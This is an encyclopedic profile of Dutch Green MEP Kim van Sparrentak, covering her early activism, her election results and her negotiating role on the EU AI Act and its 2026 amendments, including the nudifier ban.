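# Kim van Sparrentak: Dutch Green MEP and digital policy legislator

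## From climate campaigner to the European Parliament

Kim van Sparrentak (born 16 October 1989) is a Dutch politician who has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 2 July 2019. She was first elected for GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, and sits in the Greens/EFA group of Green and regionalist parties. Most of her legislative work concerns digital policy. She negotiated for her group on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and on the Act's 2026 amendments. She also led Parliament's work on addictive design in apps and on data about short-term rentals.

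Van Sparrentak comes from Zeeland, a coastal province in the south-west of the Netherlands. Parliament's page, the more official source, gives her birthplace as Vlissingen, while EU Monitor's *K. (Kim) van Sparrentak M.Sc* gives neighbouring Middelburg. She went to secondary school in Middelburg, which may explain the discrepancy.

Van Sparrentak told the Dutch Design Foundation in an interview that she became interested in politics at that school. The Netherlands had introduced a "1,040-hour standard", which kept pupils at school for extra hours, often without lessons to fill them. Pupils called these "detention hours" and protested, and van Sparrentak joined them. As she remembers it, the police came and beat some of the pupils. "That was really the moment for me," she said. Soon afterwards she spoke at consultation evenings about a new nuclear plant in Zeeland, where the other attendees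 were mostly much older and mainly talked about jobs. She thought the people who would have to live with the plant should have more of a say.

Van Sparrentak gave this account of her beginnings at 34, as a sitting MEP, so she has probably tidied it somewhat. But it fits what she did next, which was largely youth politics and energy. She studied political science, future planet studies and urban environmental management. Progressive Governance's *Kim van Sparrentak*, a speaker profile from 2022, lists her master's degree as from Wageningen. The only dates come from a careers aggregator, Humantic AI's *Kim Van Sparrentak*, which lists her at the University of Amsterdam from 2009 to 2012 and at Wageningen from 2012 to 2014. These dates and the job dates below are best read as approximate.

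As a student she co-chaired the Amsterdam branch of DWARS, the youth wing of GroenLinks, according to her biography on EU Agenda. She also joined the climate and energy working group of the Federation of Young European Greens, an umbrella for green youth organisations, and later became its co-president (from June 2017 to May 2018, according to Humantic AI). From 2016 to 2017 she also worked for Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, handling communications on sustainable transport. In April 2018 she moved to WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation, to campaign to close the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2. She still worked there when she stood for the European Parliament.

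None of these jobs had much to do with technology companies. Her EU Agenda biography is headed "From climate activist to internal market politician", a change she made through the committee she joined in Brussels.

### Two elections and a party merger

GroenLinks placed Van Sparrentak seventh on its list for the 2019 European Parliament election, according to the Dutch Electoral Council (Kiesraad)'s *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing van de leden van het Europees Parlement* (2019), which suggests that the party did not expect her to win a seat. It won three seats.

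Preference votes explain the gap. Dutch voters choose one candidate on a party's list, and a candidate with enough personal votes can win a seat ahead of those placed higher on the list. Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van de verkiezingsuitslag van het Europees Parlement* (2019), the official result, records 5,497,813 valid votes for 26 Dutch seats, or about 211,454 votes per seat. GroenLinks received 599,283, enough for two full seats, and gained a third when the Electoral Council distributed the remaining seats. Within each list, seats go first to candidates who have personally won more than a tenth of the votes needed for a full seat, here about 21,145, in order of their totals. Five GroenLinks candidates passed that threshold.

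| Place on the list | Candidate | Personal votes | Won a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bas Eickhout | 263,034 | Yes |
| 2 | Tineke Strik | 149,628 | Yes |
| 7 | Kim van Sparrentak | 32,505 | Yes |
| 5 | Sabine Klok | 26,949 | No |
| 3 | Eline van Nistelrooij | 26,250 | No |

Van Nistelrooij would have taken the third seat if list order had decided it. Van Sparrentak finished 5,556 votes ahead of Klok. Her highest vote was in Rotterdam, where she lived. She received 5,662 votes there, about one in six of her total, and Eickhout was the only GroenLinks candidate who received more. In the Middelburg district, which covers Zeeland, she received only 868 votes, but that was about 11 per cent of the GroenLinks vote there, twice her share of the party's vote nationally.

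At the next election, on 6 June 2024, GroenLinks ran on a joint list with the Partij van de Arbeid (PvdA), the Dutch social democrats. Van Sparrentak was fourth on the list. It won 1,314,428 votes and eight of the 31 Dutch seats, two more than the radical-right PVV in second place, according to Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag van de verkiezing* (2024). She received 128,336 personal votes, the third-highest total on the list, behind Eickhout, who was ranked first and received 676,268, and Marit Maij, who was ranked third and received 182,317. Mohammed Chahim, ranked second, received 65,274.

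Her personal vote had almost quadrupled, partly because the joint list drew more than twice as many votes as GroenLinks had alone in 2019. Her share of her list's vote also rose, from 5.4 to 9.8 per cent, though she stood three places higher on the ballot.

The eight winners then joined two different groups in Parliament. A Dutch ballot list decides who gets a seat, but not which group they join. Groups bring together members from different countries, usually according to the European parties to which their national parties belong, and GroenLinks and the PvdA had not merged at that level. GroenLinks-PvdA presented the arrangement to voters as "One team, two European parties". Eickhout was a lead candidate for the European Greens, and Chahim was a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the social democratic group. Van Sparrentak returned to Greens/EFA, while Chahim stayed with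 S&D. NL Times (2025) still noted the split the following year, as the two parties prepared to let members vote on founding a new party.

In March 2026 GroenLinks and the PvdA announced the name of their new party, Progressief Nederland, or PRO (NL Times, *GroenLinks-PvdA union unveils new name*, 2026). *Naamgeving fracties* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a 3 June letter to Dutch MPs, explained that both parties would cease to exist as associations once the merger was formalised. On 13 June delegates in 's-Hertogenbosch approved the merger with more than 95 per cent of the vote in each party (Hoekman, *Grün und Rot fusionieren*, 2026).

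That left the new party's European affiliation undecided. On the day of the congress, the European Green Party's *Europese Groenen verwelkomen nieuwe Nederlandse partij PRO en start van aansluitingsdebat* (2026) welcomed both the party and the start of a debate about its affiliation. Having members in two groups is awkward for a single party, and the debate could eventually affect where van Sparrentak sits. In July 2026, EUmatrix's *Kim VAN SPARRENTAK* listed her party as Progressief Nederland and her group as still Greens/EFA.

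### How an MEP shapes a law

The group decides much of what an individual member gets to do. MEPs cannot introduce EU laws themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. For most laws, including the digital ones in this report, Parliament and the Council have to agree on the same text.

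In Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee, or sometimes to two jointly, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The political groups compete for these posts under a points system, so larger groups get more of them. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's changes and leads the negotiations. Every other group can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal and negotiates for that group.

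Members then table amendments, each of which would change, add or delete a particular piece of the text. There can be thousands on a contested law. To avoid voting on them all one by one, the rapporteur and the shadows meet and try to combine them into compromise amendments that a majority can support. Much of a shadow's influence comes from these negotiations. Greens/EFA had 53 of 720 seats at the start of the 2024 term and could not win a vote alone, but a rapporteur short of a majority may need its votes and will accept changes to the text in return.

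After the committee vote, and a plenary vote if members ask for one, Parliament has a negotiating position. The rapporteur takes it into trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Council and the Commission that the shadow rapporteurs also attend. The three sides negotiate until they have a deal, and then the full Parliament and the Council vote on it. By this stage the text is hard to change, since a new amendment could reopen the whole deal, so groups mostly have to decide whether they can accept the result.

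An own-initiative report follows a shorter path. Parliament writes it without a proposal from the Commission. It has a rapporteur, shadow rapporteurs, amendments and a plenary vote, but no trilogue, because there is no law to negotiate. Parliament can use the report to ask the Commission to propose a law, but the Commission may refuse. Van Sparrentak has led one file of each kind, an own-initiative report on addictive design and a binding regulation on short-term rental data.

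### Committees, the intergroup and other digital files

Since 2019 her main committee has been Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which handles product standards, customs and much of Parliament's work on online platform law. She was her group's coordinator there during her first term, according to Greens/EFA's *Kim Van Sparrentak*. A coordinator bids for reports on the group's behalf and helps decide which colleague takes which file, so she had some say over the group's work beyond her own dossiers. She has also been a substitute on the Employment and Social Affairs Committee, where substitutes can speak, table amendments and vote when a full member from their group is absent.

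From 2020 to 2022 she also sat on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, a temporary body that wrote recommendations but could not amend laws. Her EU Agenda biography lists her priorities there as non-discrimination, the protection of workers and the environmental footprint of AI. The last is the most obvious link to her earlier career.

In November 2022 she became co-chair of Parliament's LGBTI Intergroup, according to a later version of Progressive Governance's *Kim van Sparrentak*. An intergroup is an informal group of members from different parties who share an interest in a subject, and it has no legislative role. A more recent biography for a privacy and data protection conference, CPDP's *Kim van Sparrentak*, still lists her as co-chair of what is now the LGBTIQ+ Intergroup, a member of IMCO and a substitute on the employment committee.

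She is gay and has described LGBTI rights as her "most emotional fight". She told the Dutch Design Foundation that she had joined Pride marches in Belgrade and Skopje, where the presence of an MEP brings more police protection, and that it can take her days to recover. In the same interview she linked this activism to her work on digital policy, saying that the share of young people in Zeeland who considered homosexuality normal had fallen from 41 to 25 per cent in five years and that she wanted an end to "polarizing recommendation algorithms". She gave no evidence in the interview that algorithms had caused the fall.

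Her underlying complaint in most of what she says about technology is that companies make money from steering people. Her picture of a bad future comes from *We Will Rock You*, the musical with songs by Queen, in which a ruler uses algorithms to decide what everyone wears, eats and listens to. Her remedies are competition policy, the break-up of monopolies and control over recommendation systems.

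Van Sparrentak had a chance to pursue some of these goals in two large laws of her first term. She co-signed 229 amendments to the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and explain their moderation decisions, and requires the very largest to assess the risks their services create. She co-signed 141 amendments to the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for "gatekeepers", the few companies that control access to large online markets. For example, it bans them from ranking their own products above those of rivals. She also co-signed 131 amendments to the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. The directive makes it easier for them to claim employee status and requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account.

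These totals measure activity, not influence. An amendment that changes one word in a preamble counts as much as one that would ban a business practice, and several members often sign the same text. Some amendments fail in committee, and others become part of a compromise that several people could fairly claim to have written. Judging what she achieved on a file requires comparing her proposals with the final law.

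Algorithmic management, an issue raised by the Platform Work Directive, affects more than delivery riders. Warehouses and offices also use software to assign tasks, monitor staff or judge their performance. In 2025 Parliament addressed the practice across the workplace in an own-initiative report, which van Sparrentak also worked on. The report covered both of her committee subjects, digital rules and employment.

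She has recently put more emphasis on digital sovereignty, which CPDP lists as one of her two main concerns, alongside the human side of digitalisation. The term usually means Europe's ability to run its essential digital services without depending on a few foreign companies. Her older EU Agenda biography mentions breaking Big Tech's power over society but not digital sovereignty. The two aims overlap because the dominant firms are mostly American, but one can be met without the other. A European cloud company with a captive market would be good for sovereignty and could still treat its customers badly.

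## Negotiating the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Van Sparrentak co-signed hundreds of amendments to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, while the EU chose binding rules.

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse in an unrelated part of life as a result. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

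The next category is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others fall within eight listed areas, including education, hiring, policing, migration and access to public benefits. The developer (the "provider") must manage the system's risks, check the data used to build it, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The organisation that uses it (the "deployer") must follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of it.

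Separate transparency rules require chatbots to make clear that they are machines and deepfakes to carry a label. The Act places hardly any obligations on most other AI, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on them, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

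### Two negotiators and their amendments

Two committees handled the Act jointly, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for the internal market committee (IMCO), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Greens/EFA also had two shadow rapporteurs, van Sparrentak in IMCO and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE. In public, Lagodinsky mostly spoke about surveillance and fundamental rights, and van Sparrentak about large models, energy use and technology companies. They signed their amendments together, so it is hard to tell from the text who wrote what.

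The lead committees received more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) lists amendments by Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and two other Greens, Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä, throughout the first two articles, which set out the Act's purpose and scope. All of these would fall without a vote if the committees adopted a single compromise on those articles, which they did in May 2023.

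One of the amendments would have deleted the exemption for military AI. Parliament kept the exemption, and the final Act extended it to national security. Another amendment would have deleted an exemption for foreign police forces working with the EU. Five other sets of MEPs, from the Left to the French far right, proposed the same deletion. The final Act kept that exemption too, but only for authorities that offer adequate safeguards.

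The Greens' reasoning is clearest in the amendments to the Act's preamble. Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes 296 amendments that Alametsä signed in the two lead committees. She and van Sparrentak signed 296 together, so van Sparrentak very probably signed all of them.

The Greens' proposals went much further than the final Act. They wanted to ban credit scoring, nearly all emotion recognition, constant monitoring of workers and pupils, and any AI that decides whether to refuse or reclaim welfare benefits. They also wanted outside inspectors to check every high-risk system before it went on sale, whereas under the final Act most developers in the listed areas can check their own. One amendment would have allowed realistic AI images of a real person only for artistic or expressive purposes, or with that person's explicit consent. The 2024 Act requires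 only a label on such images, and a ban on nudifiers came only with the 2026 amendments.

### Biometric surveillance in public spaces

Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Police can do it live, or later with recorded footage. The Commission proposed to ban live use by police in public spaces, except to look for victims such as missing children, to prevent an attack or other threat to life, or to find suspects in 32 types of crime if the maximum sentence was at least three years. It classed use on recorded footage as high-risk, so police could continue it under certain conditions.

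The Greens' amendments removed all three exceptions and also banned retrospective use. The Greens argued that stored footage amounts to a "surveillance time machine" that could let the police trace a person's movements and contacts years into the past.

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 gave them most of this. It banned live identification without exceptions and allowed retrospective identification only to prosecute serious crimes, with a judge's prior authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The group's announcement that MEPs had voted to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance was slightly too strong, but the vote was still a success for the campaigners. Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, described it in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) as in many ways a win for fundamental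 rights. The centre-right European People's Party had tried and failed at the last minute to overturn the committees' agreement on biometric surveillance.

Parliament gave up much of the ban in the trilogues, where the member states wanted to keep police powers. The text it approved on 13 March 2024 restored all three exceptions for live identification, though they were somewhat narrower than in the Commission's proposal. The list of crimes shrank from 32 to 16, and the required maximum sentence rose to at least four years. Retrospective identification is again high-risk rather than banned. Police need authorisation for it from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request this up to 48 hours after they start, and they need none for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts linked to the crime.

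Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and others, called the safeguards on retrospective facial recognition too easy for police to circumvent. It also argued that the Act paves the way to legalising some live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. The Act does this only indirectly, because each country decides whether its police may use the exceptions, but a government that wants to allow them now has a European model for its law. The groups also objected that the national security exemption could let governments introduce mass surveillance without the Act's safeguards.

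Lagodinsky conceded part of this on the day of the vote. In a statement from Greens/EFA (2024), he said that protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", though he thought the group had substantially improved on the Commission's proposal.

His case is stronger on the other bans. The Commission had not proposed to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing or the sorting of people by sensitive traits such as sexual orientation. The final Act restricts all three, but with large gaps. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, but Parliament had also wanted to include police and border guards. The police may not use a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime, but may still use software that predicts where crimes will happen.

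The rights groups had already lost on migration in Parliament, whose 2023 position did not ban AI in illegal pushbacks at the border or in discriminatory profiling of migrants, as Chander and Jakubowska pointed out. The final Act allows AI lie detectors in migration procedures as high-risk systems, although the Greens had called such tools incompatible with fundamental rights in their amendments. It also gives the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply. Amnesty International and its partners concluded that the Act sets up a separate and weaker legal regime for migrants.

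### Fundamental rights impact assessments

A developer's risk assessment cannot cover everything, since the same software may be harmful in some offices but not others. The Greens therefore wanted a second assessment, of how the system would affect people's rights where it was used. Under their amendment, both the developer and the deployer of a listed high-risk system would carry out this assessment before each deployment and publish the result in an EU database. A supervisory authority could review it.

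The Commission's proposal did not require such impact assessments. MEPs pressed for them when the committees debated the amendments on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Parliament's 2023 position then required deployers to carry them out in nearly all the listed high-risk areas. A deployer that found no way to reduce the risks could not have used the system.

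The final Act kept the assessment but dropped that consequence. It also limited the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer who uses AI to select job applicants does not have to carry out an assessment. Deployers must list the risks and the steps they will take if harm occurs, but the Act does not explicitly require them to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish summaries of their assessments. Van Sparrentak's group secured a duty that the Commission had not proposed, but an organisation could satisfy it largely with paperwork.

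### The Dutch child benefits scandal as a test

Van Sparrentak's boldest claim for the Act, made in the Greens/EFA statement of March 2024, was that people facing an automated decision by their government would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as they had in the Dutch child benefits scandal.

In that scandal, from about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Small mistakes, such as a missing signature, could lead to a demand to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

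From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but did not know why they had scored so high, and the parents knew even less.

The AI Act would class a system like this as high-risk, as it does any AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer would have to examine the training data for bias, which ought to have exposed the use of nationality. The tax office would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register its use of the system in a public database and tell parents about it. A parent could demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and complain to a supervisory authority.

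Each of these protections has limits. A tax office could argue that its model is not on the high-risk list because it only chooses which files to check and does not judge entitlement. Developers can also declare that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs a minor or preparatory task. Amnesty International and its partners blame this exemption on industry lobbying. It would probably not apply here, because the Act does not allow it for systems that profile people. But software that only follows rules written by humans may not count as AI under the Act, even if it harms people.

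The right to an explanation has a similar weakness. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output. In the Dutch case, an official's review came between the score and the demand for repayment, so the authorities could say that the decision was based on that review. Even a good explanation would not cancel the debt. The rights groups also criticised the lack of a right to representation, which matters for people who cannot challenge a tax office alone. They added that public-interest organisations cannot lodge complaints, but this seems doubtful, because the article on complaints is open to any "natural or legal person".

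Much of the harm had causes other than the model. The tax office also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The harsh repayment rule came from how officials and judges read Dutch law, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019, so a fairer algorithm would have selected different parents but still subjected them to the same rule.

So "never again" is too strong a claim. The Act would have given parents a better chance of finding out that a model had singled them out, and why. That would have been useful because discrimination of this kind was already illegal, and the Dutch privacy regulator later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. But the Act permits, under conditions, AI that determines whether authorities refuse or reclaim benefits, which the Greens had wanted to ban. It also gave public authorities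 until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

### Energy and water

The Commission's proposal left environmental reporting to voluntary codes of conduct. The Greens proposed amendments that would require high-risk systems to measure, record and reduce their waste and their use of energy and other resources over their whole life.

Parliament adopted much of this in June 2023. Its position required that high-risk systems be able to log their energy consumption and that developers of large models measure and reduce their energy and resource use. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), van Sparrentak credited her group with these provisions and warned that data centres were "guzzling energy".

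The final Act requires much less. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Act also calls for standards bodies to develop procedures to reduce high-risk systems' use of energy and other resources, but companies do not have to follow these standards.

The AI Act requires developers to include energy consumption in technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, but they do not have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most powerful. The Act does not require developers to report water use, a gap that Amnesty International and its partners noted. The Dutch Design Foundation therefore overstated the rules when it wrote, in its interview with van Sparrentak, that the Act requires AI developers to be transparent about water and energy consumption. That is the interviewer's wording,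 so she may not have put it that way.

An example in the same interview was an image generator that would show how much energy a picture takes, supposedly a full iPhone battery's worth. The Act does not require that either. Van Sparrentak herself said in March 2024 that the largest models would have to be more transparent about their energy use. This is accurate if it means transparency towards regulators, who had no general right to such figures before the Act.

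### Rules for the largest models

Demand for rules on general-purpose models came late. The rapporteurs' first draft for Parliament had no amendments on these models, according to Open Future, which works on open access to digital resources. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months most of Parliament wanted binding rules.

Parliament's 2023 position required developers of "foundation models", its term for large models with many uses, to assess and reduce risks before release, check their training data and register the models in an EU database. The same obligations applied to open-source models, as Open Future noted.

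Van Sparrentak welcomed this as the first attempt anywhere to set strict rules for such models. In the same statement she said AI had the potential for both "incredible developments and dangerous risks to humanity". She went on to talk about "surveillance states", "tech capitalism", bias and emissions, dangers that come from what governments and companies do with AI. Her phrase "risks to humanity" recalls the loud public debate in the spring of 2023 about whether AI could escape human control or even cause extinction, but she mentioned neither possibility. She has been cautious about the distant future, telling the Dutch Design Foundation that nobody can know exactly what forms AI will take within 50 years, and that today's laws must be resilient anyway.

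Industry immediately objected to the rules for foundation models. In an open letter of June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned that Parliament's text would bring high compliance costs and liability risks and drive innovative companies out of Europe. In November the French, German and Italian governments made a similar argument. They wanted the Act to regulate particular uses of AI, and developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising model developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

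Their argument has some force, because a small developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with its model, and American rivals can afford more lawyers. But if only the final product is regulated, a hospital or school has to answer for faults in a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Van Sparrentak later said her side had fought an "unprecedented Big Tech lobby". Some of the strongest resistance also came from European governments that wanted to protect European companies.

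The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with two levels of duties. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also give technical information to companies that build on their models. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", so most smaller developers are not subject to them. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The preamble's examples of systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control.

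These are the rules behind van Sparrentak's statement that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "will now have to be fully tested before entering the EU". The Act requires testing of the most powerful models, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. According to the preamble, testing should take place especially before release.

However, the word "fully" is too strong. The developer runs the tests or chooses who does, and no authority has to approve the model before Europeans can use it. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, but would normally do so after the model is on the market. Both products she named were available in the EU when she spoke, and the Act gave models released before August 2025 two more years to comply.

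## Amending the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act before most of it applied. The requirements for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. But standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show developers how to comply, and governments were behind in setting up the authorities that would supervise developers.

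The Commission's proposal became known as the AI omnibus. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the proposal would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on a Commission decision that enough help with compliance was available. The Commission also wanted to drop the 2024 Act's rule that a developer who decides a system in a listed area is not high-risk must still enter it in a public database.

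Van Sparrentak again negotiated for Greens/EFA in IMCO, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party MEP who sits with the group, did so in LIBE. The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The Greens saw no need to reopen the Act. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) called the proposal "an attempt at de-regulation under the pretext of cutting red tape".

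### Where the nudifier ban came from

The Commission had not proposed a ban on nudifiers, AI tools that make nude or sexual images of a real person without consent. A scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, revived the Greens' earlier idea of restricting such images.

In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. xAI restricted the feature, but AI Forensics found that users could get round the restrictions.

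On 15 January, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission is supposed to review the list of banned uses every year, but had missed its first deadline the previous August. It called the Grok images illegal, but confirmed in March that EU law did not ban AI systems that could make them.

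Greens/EFA (2026) announced on 18 March that Parliament's position included a ban "thanks to a Greens/EFA initiative". This claim is plausible, since Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that the lead MEPs' first draft had no ban, and van Sparrentak said her side "had to push hard against Conservatives". But other groups were also considering amendments, and the January letter had support well beyond the Greens.

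Governments were at least as important. By late February Spain had proposed its own ban in the Council. In responses collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported a ban, and Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Finland opposed any new prohibitions because they could push adoption too close to the August deadline. According to The Next Web, France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the omnibus if it did not include a ban. The Council added one to its position on 10 March, a day before the main groups in Parliament reached their own deal.

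Greens/EFA can therefore fairly claim to have played an important part in Parliament, but a ban would probably have come without the group, because four governments, including those of the EU's two largest countries, had made it a condition of supporting the whole law.

### The April breakdown

The two committees adopted Parliament's position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules, a ban on nudifiers, and lighter AI Act obligations for products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys.

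The proposal on products led to the worst dispute of the negotiations. The AI Act divides product safety laws into two lists. Manufacturers of products covered by the first list, such as toys and lifts, have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product's own safety law. Manufacturers of products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, mainly have to follow the product's own law, and the Commission has to take the AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law. Parliament's negotiators wanted to move laws from the first list to the second, and the Council resisted.

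Kokalari argued that companies needed to know whether their products were high-risk. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". The manufacturer of a medical scanner, for example, already has to show that the device is safe. A second set of documents for its software costs money and may add little if the two laws require much the same thing. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimated the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion.

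Van Sparrentak called the EPP's plan "not simplification, but complexification", because it would replace one standard for high-risk AI with twelve. Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs on the original Act, made the same objection. The objection is strongest for companies that supply AI for many kinds of product. A company that only makes lifts would still have one safety law to follow. Existing product laws may also miss problems specific to AI, such as bias or unpredictable behaviour, so removing the AI Act's requirements is safe only if equivalent ones replace them.

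The trilogue that began on 28 April ended without a deal after twelve hours. Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the new dates but could not agree on the product laws. Van Sparrentak called the outcome a "German EPP coup together with the far right at the highest level". In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA alleged that the EPP and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had acted on orders from German chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Kokalari replied that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act, and that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

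Some of van Sparrentak's account fits what others reported. Merz had publicly backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and the German company Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". The EPP and the three groups to its right had enough seats for a majority without the centre or the left. But the Greens' statement contained no evidence of orders from Merz or von der Leyen, and "coup" is a poor description of a rapporteur defending a position that Parliament had adopted by a large majority.

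Her warning about timing was better founded. Without a deal, the original high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August, before the standards were ready, though this was not quite the "total legal vacuum" she predicted. Laura Caroli, who had advised Benifei in the first AI Act negotiations, also warned that the delay could cause the omnibus to fail and damage the work on standards.

### The deal and the final vote

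Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, though the Dutch government dates it to 6 May in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). They moved only machinery to the second list. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, they also considered exempting medical devices and toys but left those exemptions out of the compromise.

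The committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the result by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
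|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández writes in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that they thought the deal did not simplify the rules enough. Greens/EFA and The Left complained in the debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though both welcomed the nudifier ban. Most Greens then voted for the deal, while most of The Left voted against it.

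Van Sparrentak was probably among the 35 Greens who voted for it, since she praised the result the same day. In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026), she called it "a Green win especially for women and children" and said European industry now knew when and how the Act would apply.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

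### What changed for high-risk AI

The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the Commission cannot extend the delay by deciding that the standards are not ready.

Some high-risk systems may never have to comply, because the Act generally exempts those already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool released in autumn 2027 and use it for years without it having to meet the high-risk requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. Systems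 used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

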